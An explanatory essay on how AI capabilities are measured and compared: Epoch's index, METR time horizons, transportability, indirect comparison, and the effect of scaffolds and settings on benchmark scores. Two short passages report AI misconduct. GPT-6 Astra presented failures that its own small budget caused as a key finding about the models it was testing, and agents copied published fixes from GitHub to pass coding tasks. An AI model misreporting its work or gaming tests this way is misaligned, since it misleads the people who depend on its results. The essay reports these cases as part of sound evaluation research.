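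The fitted equation reproduced scores fairly well. It explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. However, Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well. If no system has ever solved a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. For this reason, Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, builds puzzles whose difficulty can be estimated in advance.

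The index has since moved to a Bayesian method, which yields a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that this justifies the uncertainty estimates better and allows direct comparisons between models. By mid-2026 the index used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the details:

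- A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% say little about how able it is.
- Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These two models have no uncertainty by construction, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them.
- Slopes differ between benchmarks. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, a test of machine learning tasks.

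Epoch also lowers perfect scores to 99.9%, since the probability distribution it uses cannot produce exactly 100%. The choice of cap matters because 99.9% is 6.9 in logits, while 99% is only 4.6. Tim H (2026) criticized the index on this point in November, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

### How much a few points mean

Epoch uses the index to rank models and track progress over time. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

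The leading models are often only a couple of points apart. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. A two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. It would raise a score of 50% to 60% on ARC-AGI and to 54% on WeirdML.

Such a lead is also within the scores' uncertainty. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals 3 to 5 points wide for four earlier record holders, o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. A model's score can also change without the model being retested, because Epoch refits all the scores together whenever it adds data. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Whatever the cause, this two-point rise from Lee's figure was as large as the lead Lee had reported.

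A point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* suggests that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive at any level. The essay *General capability* compares the index with IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals in both. The objection is right, since the size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. But it matters more for claims about the speed of progress than for rankings, which depend only on the order of the models.

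A scale with more natural units has a similar problem. The evaluation group METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human, and reports the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to 228 of these tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. An AI therefore needed much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

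### When one number is not enough

All of this assumes that systems differ along a single dimension. If B is better than A at mathematics but worse at repairing software, one ability score per system cannot predict both results.

Lee's figures show a reversal of this kind. GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall and set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but it scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split on 206 professional tasks, where the newer GPT-6.2 Astra came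 first overall but was weak at software engineering.

Epoch has also tested leading models on its own staff's work, such as analyzing data, designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders check each output against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. A human would still have had to fix all of that work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

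In November, Hong tested the successors of both models and four others (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A high position on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. These results are weaker evidence about which model is better. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in October, which matches their close positions on the index, but Mantell and Stewart count only 11 tasks in that round, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Epoch also chose the tasks, and a hospital's or a bank's work might favor a different model.

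Ho and colleagues knew that a single number was a simplification and chose it to see how well the simplest model would work. The model predicts benchmark scores quite well. An analyst who wants more detail can estimate several abilities for each system, but then needs links between tests for each ability. For example, shared mathematics problems do not help to compare two agents' skill at repairing software.

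### Anchor tasks that favor one system

A task can be easier for one system than for another of the same ability. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*. In a school exam, a word problem about sailing might favor children who sail. An AI system might have an advantage because the task and its solution were in its training data, or because the task suits tools that only that system has.

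Suppose B had seen a third of the anchor tasks in training and solves all of those. To reach 65% overall, it needs to solve only 47.5% of the rest. A still solves 40% of the rest, so B's lead on those tasks is 0.3 logits instead of 1.02. If B had seen 42% of the anchor tasks, it could reach 65% without being any better than A.

An analyst can look for such tasks by checking whether one developer's systems do unusually well on them, given their results on the other tasks. This works if most of the anchors are fair. But if every anchor is easier for B by the same amount, the results look the same as they would if B were more able by that amount. As with unlinked tests, the analyst then needs outside information, such as proof that the tasks were written after both developers had finished training.

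An unusually good result can be fair. Claude's strength on SWE-bench Verified may reflect programming skill that would carry over to a customer's code, or it may reflect memorized answers, which would not. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but testing Claude on new tasks of the same kind can. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and that its index will then overestimate their models.

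### Scores that developers withheld

The fitting procedure ignores missing scores. This is harmless if they are missing for reasons unrelated to how the system performed, for example if the benchmark came out after the system had been withdrawn. But if the developer saw the scores and withheld the bad ones, the results are biased, because the procedure treats the published scores as typical.

Suppose a system takes ten benchmarks, and its results scatter around its true ability with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. If the developer publishes only the best five, the published results will overstate the system's ability by 0.22 logits on average. On Epoch's scale, that is about 1 point if the benchmarks are as steep as ARC-AGI and nearly 3 points if they are as shallow as WeirdML. The leading models often differ by about 3 points.

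Epoch accepts that relying only on developers' reports could bias the index, so it adds its own test results and those from independent leaderboards, which appear regardless of the outcome. This works well for models that Epoch can run, though some bias remains because the scores developers selected stay in the data. For an agent that outsiders cannot use, the only available scores may be the ones its developer chose to report.

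### Ability and accuracy

Even with perfect data, an analyst has to decide what the comparison should measure. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that average accuracy and latent ability belong to different theories of capability. With average accuracy, being capable means solving a large share of a given set of tasks, all counted equally. In item response theory, capability is a hidden quantity that produces the answers, and some tasks reveal more about it than others.

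Two systems can have the same accuracy on the same test but different ability estimates. Suppose a test has 50 tasks with a discrimination of 2 and 50 with a discrimination of 0.5. One system solves 40 of the high-discrimination tasks and 10 of the others, while a second solves 10 of the high-discrimination tasks and 40 of the others. Both have 50% accuracy. But the two-parameter model weights each success by the task's discrimination, which gives the first system 85 points and the second 40, so its ability estimate is much higher for the first. Under the Rasch model, where every task has the same discrimination, their estimates would be equal.

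A customer whose work consists of exactly these 100 tasks has no reason to prefer the first system. Accuracy is also easier to explain and check because it does not depend on an assumed curve. The argument for latent ability is that each accuracy is measured on one set of tasks, so the 80% and 60% in the example above are not comparable without a model of difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* adds that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds or how its abilities generalize beyond the test.

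Jo and Wilson do not think either theory is strictly better, and ask evaluators to state which one they use. They also warn that both theories come from human testing and treat errors as random, whereas an AI system's results can shift systematically with question wording or test settings. If A and B attempted the anchor tasks under different settings, their estimated abilities would include the effect of those settings.

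Someone choosing an agent can use the theories together. Item response theory puts both agents on one scale, and the equation then converts their abilities into success rates for the buyer's own mix of tasks. If half of a buyer's work resembles the anchor tasks and half resembles A's own set, A should complete (40% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 60% of it and B (65% + 92%) ÷ 2 = 78%. All of these success rates are observed except the 92%, which is a prediction that is reliable only if B's lead on the anchor tasks carries over to tasks it has never attempted.

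## What can be said when the systems shared no tasks?

Often two developers test their agents on different tasks and no third system attempts both sets, so nothing links their results. A buyer can still learn something by examining how each test differs from the work the agent will do, or by measuring how hard the tasks are without using the agents' scores. Both approaches need assumptions that shared tasks would make unnecessary.

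### A changed mix and a changed success rate

*Domain shift* is a difference between the environment in which a developer tested a system and the one in which customers will use it. If w is the share of the target environment in a stratum, and r is the system's success rate on that stratum's tasks *in the target environment*, then

success in the target = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … (one term for each stratum)

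Suppose an agent solves 90% of tasks in small repositories and 50% in large ones. Its developer's test takes 80% of its tasks from small repositories and 20% from large ones, so the agent scores 82%. A bank has the opposite mix. If the developer publishes both success rates and they stay the same on the bank's tasks, the bank can calculate in advance that the agent will solve 58% of them.

But the bank's large repositories may also use an old programming language that the agent handles badly, so it solves only 30% of those tasks. The overall success rate then falls to 42%. Of the 40 points lost, 24 come from the changed mix of tasks and 16 from the lower success rate on large repositories. Reweighting the developer's two rates could not have predicted those 16 points.

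When a system's success rate on one category of task differs between two environments, the reason is often that the category contains a different mix of tasks in each. If the developer had reported its results on large repositories separately for each language, and some of those repositories used the old language, the bank could have weighted the results to match its own mix of languages.

### When reweighting is justified

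Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out in *External Validity* when researchers can apply a result from one population to another. In their example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result to New York, where people are older. If the treatment's effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the researchers can average the age-specific effects, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers who are that age. This is the weighted sum above, with ages as the strata.

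Pearl and Bareinboim next suppose that nobody recorded age, only language skill, which is correlated with age but has no influence on the treatment or the outcome. New Yorkers might differ in skill because they are older, or they might be the same age and learn languages earlier. If they learn earlier, the Los Angeles result already applies to New York, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. The recorded data can look identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability, their word for whether results from one population can be applied to another, is "a causal, not statistical notion".

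Their last example concerns something the treatment itself changes, such as a marker in the blood, so weighting by how common each level of the marker is in New York generally gives the wrong answer.

Coding tasks have equivalents of all three. Repository size resembles age if size itself makes tasks harder. The length of the written request may resemble language skill, since agents may do worse on long requests only because those tend to come from large repositories. In that case, if a bank's staff simply write longer requests, an analyst who reweights by length will predict too low a success rate. The number of files an agent edits resembles the blood marker, since it partly depends on how the agent works.

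To apply the theory, an analyst draws a diagram of what causes success and marks every cause that may work differently in the target. The success rates measured within each stratum carry over only if the strata account for all the marked differences that affect success. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers would rather list threats to a result than state the assumptions under which it holds, because an explicit assumption invites criticism. But the assumption is more useful to a buyer. A bank told that "these rates hold for Java repositories under 100,000 lines" can check whether its own repositories qualify, which it can't do if told only that "results may vary."

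### What remains without overlap

All of this requires *overlap*, meaning that the developers tested every system in every stratum that matters for the comparison. If a system was not tested in one of these strata, its success rate there is unknown but must be between 0% and 100%.

Suppose a developer's tests cover 60% of a bank's work, and its agent solves 80% of the tasks in that part. Those successes contribute 0.6 × 80 = 48 percentage points. On the other 40% of the work the agent might solve nothing or everything, so its overall success rate lies between 48% and 88%. The range is as wide as the untested share, and another 10,000 tasks of the kinds already tested would not narrow it. (The economist Charles Manski developed much of the theory of such worst-case ranges.)

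Crash rates have no maximum, so the same reasoning gives only a lower limit. A fleet with 1 crash per million miles on the roads that make up 60% of a city's driving would have an overall rate of at least 0.6 crashes per million miles.

Worst-case ranges seldom show which of two systems is better. If B solves 70% of the same 60% of the bank's work, A's ten-point lead there amounts to 6 points overall, but the untested 40% could shift the comparison by up to 40 points either way. A could be anywhere from 34 points worse than B to 46 points better. Its lead on the tested work would have to exceed about 67 points to show, without further assumptions, that A is better overall. If the tests covered 95% of the bank's work, a lead of just over 5 points would be enough.

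Assumptions about the untested tasks narrow A's range:

| Assumption about the untested 40% | Success there | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 48–88% |
| No easier than the tested part | 0–80% | 48–80% |
| Within 20 points of the tested part | 60–100% | 72–88% |
| Both | 60–80% | 72–80% |

An analyst can check the 20-point assumption by leaving out one tested stratum at a time and predicting its score from the others. If the predictions regularly miss by 30 points, the assumption is too optimistic. Passing this check is only moderately reassuring, since the developer may have skipped the untested strata because its agent fails on them.

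A small sample from the untested part is much better evidence. If the bank gives the agent 50 randomly chosen tasks from that part and the agent solves 30, the 95% interval for that part is about 46% to 74%. The overall range shrinks from 48–88% to about 67–77%, if we ignore the uncertainty in the developer's own 80%.

### Human working time as a yardstick

When a sample is impossible, an analyst may be able to predict success from how hard the tasks are. This requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on which agents attempted the tasks. The best-known one is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, which METR turned into a measure of AI ability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

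METR usually has about four engineers attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each AI on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form,

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(human time)

where p is the chance of success, α reflects the AI's ability and β is the number of logits by which success falls each time the human time doubles. The AI's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which p is 50%. It measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

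In the last section's example, agent A solved 80% of its developer's tasks and B solved 60% of its own, which put A 0.98 logits ahead if the sets were equally hard. Suppose A's tasks take a person 30 minutes and B's take 4 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 logits per doubling of task length for its software and research tasks. Four hours is three doublings of 30 minutes, so B's tasks are 1.8 logits harder, which puts B 0.82 logits ahead.

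This ranking depends on β, which varies widely. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) fitted a similar curve to over 60,000 ratings that experienced workers gave to AI output, on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the US economy. Success fell by only 0.27 logits for a tenfold increase in human time, or about 0.08 per doubling. With that slope, B's tasks are 0.24 logits harder and A is 0.74 ahead. B moves ahead if the slope is above about 0.33 logits per doubling.

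An AI that solves 60% of tasks of a given length would solve about 17% of tasks ten times as long on METR's slope, and 53% on Mertens and colleagues' slope. Some of this difference may be due to measurement, because Mertens and colleagues used workers' own reports of how long tasks take, and errors in those reports would flatten the curve. But the slope also varied within their data. They could not distinguish it from zero in about half of the job families, and they concluded that the relationship between task length and success does not carry over from one kind of work to another. An analyst therefore needs evidence that some AI systems do worse on longer tasks of the particular kind in question, and by how much, before using human time to compare two agents.

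A flat slope also makes the horizon nearly meaningless. Raising an AI's success rate from 50% to 55% on tasks of a given length multiplies its horizon by about 1.3 on METR's slope and by 5.5 on the flatter one.

### Horizons in different domains

METR's study of nine benchmarks found that leading models had time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website. Two developers selling the same model could therefore report horizons of two hours and two minutes if one tested it on programming tasks and the other on website tasks.

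In some domains, task length barely predicted success. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. The relationship may be weak partly because the length of a video isn't the time a person needs to answer a question about it. METR did not calculate horizons where the relationship was this weak. The price of freelance programming jobs also had no significant correlation with the success of OpenAI's o1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits horizons to mathematical programming problems and recommends treating these horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than as fixed properties of a model.

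Real work may differ from tests even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80% success, time horizons on METR's scale were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam inferred METR's figures from Epoch's index, so any errors in that conversion contribute to the gap, but they would have to be enormous to explain all of it.

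METR's own tasks have also become too short for the best agents. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models were weaker at judgment than at coding. The models also designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

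### How precise human time is

Even within software, time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. When METR moved to a larger set of software tasks in January, its estimates for the same models changed by between −57% and +55% (METR, 2026).

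The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of METR's 228 tasks, too few people succeeded or their times were not valid, so METR used a value from an expert. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post under a pseudonym, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as two people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. This matters little for METR's ranking, because all its AIs are measured against the same human times. But if two developers each hired their own testers, and one hired unusually fast people and the other unusually slow ones, identical agents could end up with horizons that differ by a factor of five.

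Human time also predicts average success much better than success on single tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, rather than succeeding half the time on each. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. If only human time and the AI's ability mattered, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

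### Ratings and calculated difficulty

Rating tasks costs less than paying people to do them. In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed having a language model rate each task on 18 written scales, for example for the reasoning or specialist knowledge it demands. An analyst then uses a system's past results to estimate how well it performs at each level of demand, and from that predicts its success on new tasks. These predictions worked, though less well on benchmarks that had been entirely left out of the data used to fit them. Unlike a single number such as the time a person needs for a task, a profile of several demands can show that an agent knows a lot but plans badly.

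Human ratings are less promising. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models. It compared these estimates with school grade, expert ratings, question length and other signs that a question is hard for people. Most correlations were weak. On ARC, a set of school science questions, expert ratings of easy, medium or hard had a weak positive correlation with difficulty for the models.

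The best predictor of difficulty in one dataset could fail in another. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at −0.08 in the harder MATH. Longer answers went with harder questions in MATH (0.56) but with easier ones in the exam questions of MMLU-Pro (−0.28). Kordi and colleagues' own difficulty estimates did better, as newer models that had played no part in them also scored lower on the questions estimated to be harder. Questions that are hard for one language model do seem to be hard for others, even when they aren't hard for people. But those estimates come from thousands of models attempting the same questions, and private tests lack such shared results. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' results to predict how long tasks take people and so avoids a new human study for each benchmark, has the same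 limitation.

A third approach calculates difficulty from the task itself. Hernández-Orallo does this for puzzles in which the solver has to continue a sequence, such as the weekdays backwards interleaved with the months. The difficulty, in bits, is

cost of the cheapest hint + log₂(tokens needed to follow it)

The hint is a description that lets a small language model continue the sequence correctly. It adds little to the puzzle's difficulty score if that model, given the sequence, gives the hint's wording a high probability. A puzzle therefore scores as hard if its rule is difficult to guess or takes long to carry out. Across 12 AI models and 51 puzzles, the difficulty score had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success, and the ability estimates based on it agreed fairly well (0.76) with Epoch's index for the ten models that appear in both.

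That is impressive for a measure that needs no humans and no results from the systems under test. However, simply measuring how unpredictable the visible part of the sequence is reached −0.68. The numbers also depend on which small model the analyst uses, and even with the best-performing model, only 51 of the 151 generated puzzles passed all the checks. Nobody has shown how to use this method to calculate the difficulty of repairing a bank's payment software.

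### How medicine compares drugs from separate trials

Doctors have a similar problem when two drugs have never met in the same trial. Usually, though, each maker has tested its drug against a placebo or the same older drug. In 1997 Heiner Bucher and colleagues described how to use this shared control. Compare each drug with the control in its own trial, then subtract:

advantage of A over B = (A − control in A's trial) − (B − control in B's trial)

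Here is an invented example with 200 patients in each group and results in logits.

| Trial | Drug: recovered | Control: recovered | Drug's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 40% | 20% | 0.98 |
| B's | 50% | 40% | 0.41 |

More patients recovered on B, but the patients in B's trial were more likely to recover anyway. The subtraction puts A 0.58 logits ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.17, so B could still be as good. The result combines the uncertainty from all four groups, so an indirect comparison needs roughly four times as many patients in total as a direct trial to be equally precise.

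The two trials can enroll patients with different chances of recovery, because the controls account for that, but the patients must be similar in *effect modifiers*, characteristics that change how much better a drug is than the control. If A helps mainly young people and its trial enrolled mostly young people, the subtraction will overstate A's benefit relative to B. Comparing two robotaxi companies by their ratios to human drivers can mislead for the same reason.

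A drug company often has the records of every patient in its own trial but only published averages from its rival's. In a *matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, it weights its own patients so that their average age, severity of illness and other traits match those of the rival's patients. This can correct for effect modifiers, but only those that both trials recorded, and only where the two groups of patients overlap. If the rival's trial included patients over 80 and the company's had none, weighting can't make up for their absence.

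Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. A weighted trial is about as precise as an unweighted trial with (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) patients. If 50 of 200 patients have a weight of 3 and the rest have a weight of one third, that comes to 86 patients.

Moreover, the answer applies to the rival's patients. Suppose A is better for old people and B is better for young people. If A's trial enrolled young people and B's enrolled old people, each company can correctly find that its own drug is better for the rival's patients.

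When trials have no control group, an analyst comparing them has to adjust for everything that affects recovery, not just the factors that change the treatment's effect. Specialists in these methods largely regard that as impossible. Outsiders face the same problem when two AI developers each publish a success rate on private tasks.

### A control for AI agents

A reference agent could serve the same purpose as the placebo, linking the two tests as agent C did in the last section. Each developer would run the reference agent and its own new agent on its private tasks and publish both scores, but could keep the tasks secret. This design has an advantage over drug trials because the reference agent can attempt exactly the same tasks as the new agent, whereas a patient normally gets either the drug or the placebo.

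The reference should be a fixed version of a model with openly available weights, so that no company can withdraw it or change it unnoticed. Both developers would also have to use the same published scaffold and the same limits on time and money. Otherwise a developer could widen its lead by giving the reference poor tools.

Effect modifiers would remain a problem. Suppose A and B both beat the reference by 2 logits at programming and by 0.5 at spreadsheets. If A's developer tests only programming and B's only spreadsheets, subtracting B's margin over the reference from A's puts A 1.5 logits ahead, even though the two are equally good. Publishing separate scores for each kind of task would expose the mismatch but not supply the missing results.

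The reference must also be good enough to solve a fair share of the tasks. If it solves 1 of 100 tasks in one set and 3 of 100 in the other, the second set looks 1.1 logits easier because of a difference of only two tasks. At the present pace of progress, any fixed model would soon fail nearly everything that developers consider worth testing. Developers would need to replace the reference regularly, and to run both the old and new ones for a while so that earlier results stay comparable.

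## How much do test settings change an agent's score on the same tasks?

Developers who report scores on the same benchmark often ran their agents under different settings. One developer may have given its agent internet access, eight hours per task and a carefully tuned scaffold, while another used a simple scaffold and stopped its agent after an hour. In experiments, most changes to the settings move a score by a few points, but some nearly double it.

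A difference of a few points is often enough to change a ranking. The table shows the top two scores on four benchmarks in 2026. The Terminal-Bench scores, which measure work in a command-line terminal, are from the leaderboards on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* and *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested software repair, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

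| Benchmark | First | Second | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 64.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 61.8% | 3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-6 Astra, 87.4% | Claude Fable 5, 83.8% | 3.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Claude Opus 5, 99.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 99.1% | 0.3 |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | 100% | 97.4% (four agents) | 2.6 |

On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 80.5% in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's makers. That 3.3-point difference is almost as large as Fable 5's distance from first place.

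### Scaffolds

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare agents under common conditions (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). They found that such comparisons were rare. Others had run four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. They ran nine models on the benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service. This took 21,730 runs and about $40,000.

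Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

In December 2025 the HAL team published a more extreme case in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. These are the scores of four Claude models on the original benchmark's 45 tasks, in HAL's scaffold and in Anthropic's:

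| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 beats its successor, Opus 4.5, by 9 points in the CORE-Agent scaffold but loses to it by about 36 in Claude Code. The HAL team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. OpenAI's models can show the same effect. GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points higher in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, than in CORE-Agent.

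Differences between widely used scaffolds are usually much smaller. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, but so did running the same scaffold again. Switching models changed 26%. On 445 other tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons between scaffolds. (Opus 5.5 now solves about 93% of this benchmark, and Epoch AI marks it as flawed.)

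The exceptions went in both directions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, probably in part because it stopped when a response hit the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the rest. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where three scaffolds scored within 2 points of each other for GLM-5.3 and for Kimi K3 but differed by up to 7.5 points for Inkling.

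Scores on questions that require web research may be more sensitive to test settings. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of such questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, or 14 points higher if attempts that crashed because of a software fault count as failures. The worst scaffold also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had published a prediction before the tests that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but on the harder questions the most capable Claude model gained the most from a better scaffold.

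Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalyzed HAL's data and found that, for a given benchmark and cost, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. Dan and colleagues found that the model explained more, at 2.7% of the variation in outcomes compared with 0.3% for the scaffold. Both findings can be right, because the measured importance of scaffolds depends a lot on how bad the worst one in the comparison is. HAL mixed specialized scaffolds with a general one that suited many tasks poorly, while Dan and colleagues compared three that all worked fairly well.

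### Internet access, prompts and effort

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from public projects, so an agent with internet access may be able to download the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts, and the researchers discarded those runs. On an earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro, one leading model copied solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it no longer solved 114 of them, equal to about 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Programmers use the internet at work, so an offline test is less realistic in that respect, but a customer's new bug has no published fix to download.

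Prompts seem to matter less than they used to, at least on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same questions, while Epoch measured 55% and suspected that different settings explained the gap.

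An agent's instructions can also affect its score. AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark, instructs agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even after finding the right information. The benchmark also instructs agents to leave the answer blank when they can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions required an answer in every case. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong.

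Most current models have a setting for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much they work through a problem before acting. In HAL's tests of 2025 models, raising it left accuracy unchanged or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. The setting can matter more for newer models. Snorkel AI's page also lists results for OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, where Claude Opus 5 scored 44.3% at maximum effort and 36.9% at high effort. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 39.3%, so it ranks below Opus 5 at maximum effort but above Opus 5 at high effort.

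### Time, memory and software

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that kept the model, scaffold and tasks fixed and changed only the computer's memory and processor limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced, twice the gap between the top two systems on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

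Extra resources up to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes and did not clearly change the score. Beyond that, they let agents use methods that would otherwise have failed. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard tools. Under strict limits, this uses up the memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need little memory, so the limits affect which model looks better. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about score gaps below 3 points unless the settings match.

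Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, released in August 2026. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs hit that limit. Most of those runs had already produced a working fix, so more time could have raised Gemini's score by at most 2 points.

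A model can also run out of room for the record of its work. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens (the pieces of text that models process). The model solved 72 of 169 tasks with a scaffold that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent got stuck, compared with 43 with a scaffold that kept the full record. Few customers would choose such a small window, but long tasks can fill larger ones too.

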